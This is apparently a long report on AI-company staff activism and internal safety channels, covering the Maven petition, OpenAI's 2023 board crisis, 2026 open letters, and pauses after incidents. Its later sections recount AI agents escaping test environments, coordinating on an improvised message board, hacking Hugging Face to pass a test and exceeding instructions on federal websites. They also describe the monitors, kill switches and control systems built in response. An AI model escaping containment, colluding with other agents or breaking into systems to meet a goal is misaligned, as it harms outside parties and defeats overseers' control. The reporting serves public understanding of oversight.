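The petitioners mainly wanted Google to stay out of Project Maven, and they achieved that. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so anyone who argued in 2018 that somebody else would do the work was right. Palantir, a data analysis company, won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024.

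### Why it worked, and why it didn't last

Haydn Belfield had already studied protests like this one in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their success to a shared culture and to AI researchers' bargaining power, since companies were competing for a small number of them. He thought the prospects for further activism were uncertain.

Google in 2018 had both. Many employees had joined a company whose unofficial motto was "Don't be evil", and those who resigned could easily find other jobs. The demand was also cheap to meet. The initial contract was worth less than a hundredth of one percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, although leaked emails showed that executives expected the business to grow greatly. Google could also end its involvement without anyone else's agreement.

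These conditions changed. Google laid off about 12,000 people in January 2023, which made it harder for staff to believe they were indispensable. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, but the organisers said some of those fired had only been nearby. The following month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, and Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

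Google had also returned to military work well before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted its pledge not to build weapons, which had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, and a colleague explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. This version of the race argument might justify some military work, but Google could have kept a general ban with exceptions for particular kinds of defence.

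Staff won the policy in 2018, but management could rewrite it at any time. Employees had no contract or vote they could use to block the change, and many of the protest's organisers had left by then.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. About 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman.

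The staff campaign to reinstate Altman is the most successful collective action at any frontier lab. He was back as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. He was still running the company in 2026.

The staff's threat to leave was unusually easy to believe because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted one. They could have kept doing much the same work with much the same colleagues, while the board would have had almost no company left. Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Some probably signed out of loyalty, or because nearly everyone around them was signing.

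The evidence is mixed on whether staff overruled a board that was trying to protect the public. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dismissal did bear on safety, since a board cannot supervise safety work using false information.

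The episode shows that OpenAI's staff had enough power to decide who ran the company. They have never come close to using that power to slow the company down. Demanding a slowdown would have put their shares at risk instead of protecting them, and no rival would have offered to hire all of them to develop AI more slowly.

### Letters on military AI in 2026

Military work divided the labs again in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk".

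Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. On 28 February the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and the total later reached nearly a thousand. WrittenlyHub calls this the first time that staff of rival AI companies had organised together on military ethics. They had already organised together on other subjects, for example in the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

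The signers understood the situation well, writing that the government wanted each company to fear "that the other will give in". If both companies had refused, the Pentagon would have had much less reason to punish Anthropic. But each could win the business by agreeing first, and the staff did not threaten anything that would have made agreeing less attractive.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day that, according to WrittenlyHub, the letter launched. Altman said it included both prohibitions, but critics objected that its wording gave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic had been willing to give. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes OpenAI and Google as reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The letter may have made it harder for Altman to sign without claiming to have kept the limits,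 but it did not produce the joint refusal its signers wanted.

### What the Pacing the Frontier letter asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to create technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

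The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

A launch-day copy of the signature list for the *Pacing the Frontier* letter has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 a day later and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August.

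The open letter's signers were a small share of each company's staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. The headcounts include people in sales and administration, so the share among researchers could be much larger. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed, and Mowshowitz calls its absence conspicuous.

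Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever and people who work directly on capabilities also signed, including several on OpenAI's pretraining teams.

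OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research had pointed to the same need. According to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026), Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet replied.

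### Is a letter that the employer endorses dissent?

At Anthropic, the letter was closer to company policy than to a protest. Nolan reports that the company had published research in June arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, and the July letter makes the same point in nearly the same words. The chief executive signed the letter, so employees did not risk much by adding their names. In 1945, by comparison, Leo Szilard used his petition to try to bypass the people running the Manhattan Project and reach the president.

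Signing may have been riskier for others. Meta and Google had not endorsed the letter, and nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers chose to be anonymous. Some may have been worried about their managers, and others about strangers on the internet.

Signers also disagreed about how far to go, so the letter had to leave out what Leo Gao and Micah Carroll, both of OpenAI, most wanted to say. Gao wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Their colleague Dean Ball, who also signed, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought that having no plan for one would be negligent.

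Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, criticised the letter for this. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he compared its opening line, which says that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", to engineers who think a bridge might collapse announcing that it could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was softer than the situation deserved, but argued that stronger wording would have lost too many important signatures. He is probably right about the signatures, but it is less obvious that they justified the softer wording, because a thousand people asking for something their employers already favour give those employers no reason to act differently.

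The signers had a case for turning to the government. A lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to a less careful rival. It also has no way to verify that others have slowed down too, and making a deal with them may break competition law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarizes the shared view that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Only governments can bind every company or negotiate with China.

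This explains why they asked the government for help, but not why they made no requests of their employers. In the same letter, they could have requested some precautions that a lab can take by itself with little sacrifice. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, came closest to doing this when he commented beside his signature that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government became involved.

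Jacob Coxon's name is on the launch-day list too. About six weeks later he decided that signing was not enough, and resigned.

### What came of it by December

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that linked to the letter and borrowed its title. He went further than the letter by saying that companies must slow down now. He proposed three steps. First, labs would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

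Amodei said he had changed his mind since the 2023 calls for a pause because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not say that his staff had persuaded him, but the letter probably helped by showing him and his rivals that many of their most important employees would support a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to the essay on the day it appeared.

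Some critics did not trust the labs to pace themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was then winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit from an agreement that everyone slow down. Such an agreement may still be a good idea, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

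Competition law was a more immediate obstacle. When rival companies agree to hold back a product, courts usually treat the agreement as an attempt to exploit their customers. Amodei therefore wrote that the US government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claimed that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cited the July letter, including its line about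 the pressure on companies not to slow down unilaterally, as evidence that the coordination had begun months earlier.

The letter looks like weak evidence of a conspiracy. Its signers asked the government to act, which American antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together, and the plaintiffs do not object to it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The executives' statements in September are a harder case, because a court could ask what else the companies said to each other, although publicly agreeing that an idea is good is not the same as making a deal. The plaintiffs also do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so a unilateral slowdown, which the staff had not asked for, carried the least legal risk.

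The agreement that the government reached with the industry on 29 September did not include the waiver Amodei wanted. In this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that formalises self-regulation and refers only vaguely to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

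None of this is the international effort that the letter requested. The closest thing is an incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei praised in a footnote to his second essay. It could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it gives them no way to pace development.

Anthropic has gone furthest on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

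How much time these measures buy is uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate it:

| Measure | Estimated delay to fully automated AI research | Estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
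| Waiting period of 14 days, if Anthropic kept it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects the six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's researchers will keep working in the meantime. The estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland's group favours a pause, so it has no reason to flatter Anthropic. But the explanation is plausible, because a team that spends six weeks improving its methods can make up much of the time when training starts.

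In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is sceptical of Anthropic's whole "race to the top" because the company's lead also encourages its rivals to race, and he thinks the safety practices it wants them to copy are still woefully inadequate. Investors seem to have been less worried, as Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is poor evidence of long-term cost, but it undermines the claim that any lab that slows down alone will be punished immediately.

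### When staff have leverage

| Campaign | What staff wanted | Who took part | Pressure on the employer | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | No Google work on warfare | More than 4,000 signers, about 12 resignations | Bad publicity and the loss of scarce staff | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons | Under seven years |
| Refusal to build the air gap, 2018 | Not to build a feature for military customers | 9 engineers | The work stopped | Google postponed the feature | Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 |
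| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | About 700 of 770 staff | A credible threat to leave together | Altman returned and most of the board left | Still in effect |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | A joint refusal of two military uses | Nearly 1,000 signers | Bad publicity | OpenAI signed its own agreement | No joint refusal to last |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for tools to pace AI | 1,324 signers by August | None | Endorsements, a voluntary accord and Anthropic's own small delays | Too early to tell |

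The number of signatures explains little of the difference in outcomes. About one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven petition and won, while a similar share of staff at the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* without getting what they asked for. The nine engineers achieved something because they withheld a particular piece of work that Google needed from them. OpenAI's staff succeeded because almost all of them were ready to leave and had somewhere to go.

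Capability work only partly meets Belfield's two conditions. AI researchers are still scarce, and the best of them have more bargaining power than Google's engineers ever had, but they don't agree on what to demand. In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back, whereas the July 2026 signatories ranged from people who might want a ban to people who were not sure a slowdown would ever be needed.

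It also matters who can grant the request. Pichai could drop Maven by himself, and OpenAI's directors could resign. No lab can create an international system for pacing AI, so an employer can sincerely endorse the idea and then wait for the government. But a lab can lengthen its own waiting period. Amodei has already written that the law should require at least 60 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14. Its staff could ask him to adopt 60 days now, and he could do so without permission from Congress, China or a rival.

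## Have formal safety channels inside AI companies stopped or redirected work?

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. No resignation or petition had clearly achieved this at any lab. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. Staff had noticed warning signs before the worse incident, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests did so in time.

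### Who can stop a training run

Most frontier labs test new models for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish safety policies in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

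OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It bars the company from releasing a High model until the risks are sufficiently reduced, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. Top management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions, so on paper the group cannot stop a project by itself.

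Other labs also leave the final decision to management. Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Google DeepMind's framework refers such decisions to the company's own governance bodies. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce, but Meta's own managers would judge whether a model posed such a risk. None of these policies clearly lets safety staff halt a training run over the chief executive's objection.

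Staff on duty have some power to stop work in an emergency. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this has worked since August. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This power can prevent an accident, but it gives staff no say in what OpenAI develops.

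Anthropic's 2023 policy made an unusually strong commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever other companies did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A delay therefore depends on the judgment of people whose company would lose money from it. A defender of the change could say that the old commitment might only have given the lead to a less careful lab.

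### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find a way to pass the test. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than it gives its products.

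The attack exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. The Preparedness Framework dealt mostly with releasing models, but the danger came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, during a test meant to improve safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, covered internally used models only in some cases.

In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because agents had crashed a shared system by overloading it. The team closed a security hole and later rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or its significance. Agents set up a new board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face over the following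 days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

That account describes a failure to pass on information. In an October letter to Sam Altman, twenty House Democrats alleged something more serious, that executives had heard a warning and set it aside. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives had answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

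The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not been monitoring all the training and tests in which models used tools. In October it said its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when run on records from July. OpenAI had already used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring, which makes this result weaker evidence. The warnings are not public, so it is unclear whether the employees used a formal channel or whether anyone told the Safety Advisory Group or the board.

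OpenAI paused use of another model without a scandal prompting it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model that could work on hard problems for long periods. When the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It probably helped that people were using this model for their own work and could see what it did. In July, by contrast, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than anyone could watch.

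### The August pause

OpenAI changed course several times in the months after the attack. The table shows what most directly prompted each decision.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Most direct prompt | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Blocked research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The attack | Who gave the order |
| July to August | Invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate | A decision by management, around the time METR called for such investigations | Who argued for it inside OpenAI |
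| Announced 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The attack, and signs that the next model had reached the Critical threshold | Whether the advisory group recommended it or wanted more |
| 12 September | Promised outside evaluators lasting access | Anthropic's promise the same day | How far staff influenced it |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Another escape | Whether bad publicity contributed |
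| 28 September | Delayed a new model | Concerns among its researchers | Whether these came from routine tests |
| 18 November | Published new rules | The incidents since July | Which parts staff had proposed earlier |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

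OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The threshold therefore worked roughly as intended, since the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. It released Astra soon afterwards with stronger safeguards. The threshold affected how OpenAI trained and released the model, but did not stop the training or the release.

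Before OpenAI announced the pause, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development, citing the companies' own safety commitments and a petition from their staff. The Next Web counted several such letters but no hearings, subpoenas or rules. Pressure from Congress is unlikely to explain the emergency limits, because OpenAI imposed them immediately after the attack, but it may have encouraged the company to publicise its pause. It is unclear whether the run OpenAI paused was the one for Astra's more powerful successor, which had begun by 28 August.

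### What the outside investigators could see

In late July, METR publicly called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Around the same time, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began work inside OpenAI at the company's request.

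METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data, for six days in total. It gave them more than a thousand full transcripts of what agents had done and thought. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that, apart from cuts the report points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

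METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task. But OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The limits excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR and Redwood could therefore explain why agents cooperated, but could not establish why one team's observation never reached the people in charge or whether executives had dismissed a warning. Those last two questions matter more for judging whether the company's channels work.

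METR also acknowledged that some of its editing decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stood by its conclusions. Any evaluator who needs a company's permission to return faces the same problem. A government inspector with a legal right of entry could criticize the company more bluntly without risking future access.

### The promise to evaluators and the second pause

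In early September Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui (2026) summarises in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes as following Anthropic.

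Jacob Coxon's resignation that week had made it harder for any lab to refuse. Senator Richard Blumenthal had also written to Altman with concerns about reports that OpenAI was limiting independent accountability (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*). Employees who had worked with METR may have argued for wider access too, but no public evidence connects them with Altman's decision. Evaluators with this access could see much more than METR did in August, but they still couldn't stop a training run.

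OpenAI also said on 16 September that any employee could now report suspected misbehaviour by its models. It disclosed six more cases the same day, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Employees who want an incident published but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Had this channel existed in May, it could have brought the message board to wider attention, if the team that saw the board had understood that it was worth reporting.

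On 20 September an agent practising search tasks got out of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). But the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff should have paused the activity within 30 minutes unless they could rule out a problem. TechSpot blames a failed kill switch in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI was much faster at detecting problems than it had been in the spring, but it was still slow to act on them.

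OpenAI later said its second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came only hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions while using federal websites over the summer. If the pause began on the 20th, the new escape alone probably prompted it. If it began on the 25th, embarrassment over the government sites may have contributed. Federal policy is an unlikely explanation, because President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

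ChatGPT stayed available throughout the pause. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also decided not to resume the run in which the agent had escaped, and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task. The decision changed capability work, although it replaced one training run with another.

The clearest case of staff concerns causing a delay came on 28 September, when OpenAI postponed the model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

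The delay probably had a downside for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference was the next day, an obvious occasion to show off a new model. But AI executives were also due to meet Trump that day, so it was a good time to look careful. It is unclear whether the researchers objected on their own initiative or reported the results of tests that OpenAI had asked them to run. If they were reporting test results, a formal channel worked as intended.

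### What the new rules changed

The same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk already used in aviation and nuclear power. David Robinson urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants when he resigned a few days later.

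OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and automatically stops a run if a model gets online anyway. A central system, the Control Room, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the experiment included no way to stop it. The output also stops if the Control Room fails.

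These rules closely match the failures of the previous months. Training now happens offline because agents had reached the internet, and OpenAI has a faster switch for stopping runs because one had taken hours to stop. The rules do less to address human failures. The Safety Advisory Group did gain power, since it now has the final say when staff disagree about whether to publish an incident. But an employee who can nominate an incident for publication still can't order a halt to the run that caused it. The rules also wouldn't have forced an executive to listen to the two employees who reportedly complained about monitoring.

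Incidents prompted the response, but staff influenced it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Tomek Korbak had helped write its safety strategy. OpenAI had dismissed both by 1 October, three days after it published its guidelines on safety cases.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The third researcher was Mikita Balesni, who worked on testing and monitoring models. He and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. When news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

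A week later they published a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time. They gave further details in posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
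| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

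They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new designs that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI rejects this version of events. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also cited "a thorough investigation" that found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI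 has not said publicly what information they mishandled or how.

Both sides could be partly right. Balesni removed sensitive details from the material he shared, so he and OpenAI may disagree about which details were sensitive. People can also break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, particularly if the rule is new or vague. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the attack. Somebody hiding a leak would use that setting, but so would many people who value privacy. Because of that setting, the chats may no longer show who is right.

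The dismissals could discourage other staff from helping outside evaluators, whether or not they were justified. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what the data means, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will tell them less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to honour its promise to evaluators, make sure its models can still be monitored, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Written rules for outside contact would be the easiest to carry out, and the company could adopt them without admitting that the dismissals were wrong.

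In their letter of 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply, and no public answer is known. Whistleblower law might not have helped the researchers much either, because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking.

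The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until it had independent oversight. According to OpenAI's dates, the pause had ended four weeks before their request. Either the lawmakers had outdated information or some of the restrictions had lasted longer.

### How Anthropic responded to its own incidents

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 past runs of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached systems outside the test, according to 千龙网. The tests had taken place with an outside partner, and the network isolation was misconfigured. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

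OpenAI's disclosure in July probably prompted the search, though Anthropic might have searched anyway. Public accounts do not attribute the search to an employee's complaint. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and pausing training it considered non-essential. This pause looks narrower than either of OpenAI's because Anthropic decided which training was essential. But moving that many engineers off product work was a substantial sacrifice, and Anthropic's incidents appear to have been less severe.

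Casar was not satisfied with either company's first answers, and his office announced in September that he had asked both for more. Anthropic's larger changes were its promise to evaluators and the short delays it adopted in November. Its management made these changes voluntarily, without waiting for Congress, and could drop them, as it dropped the 2023 promise to pause.
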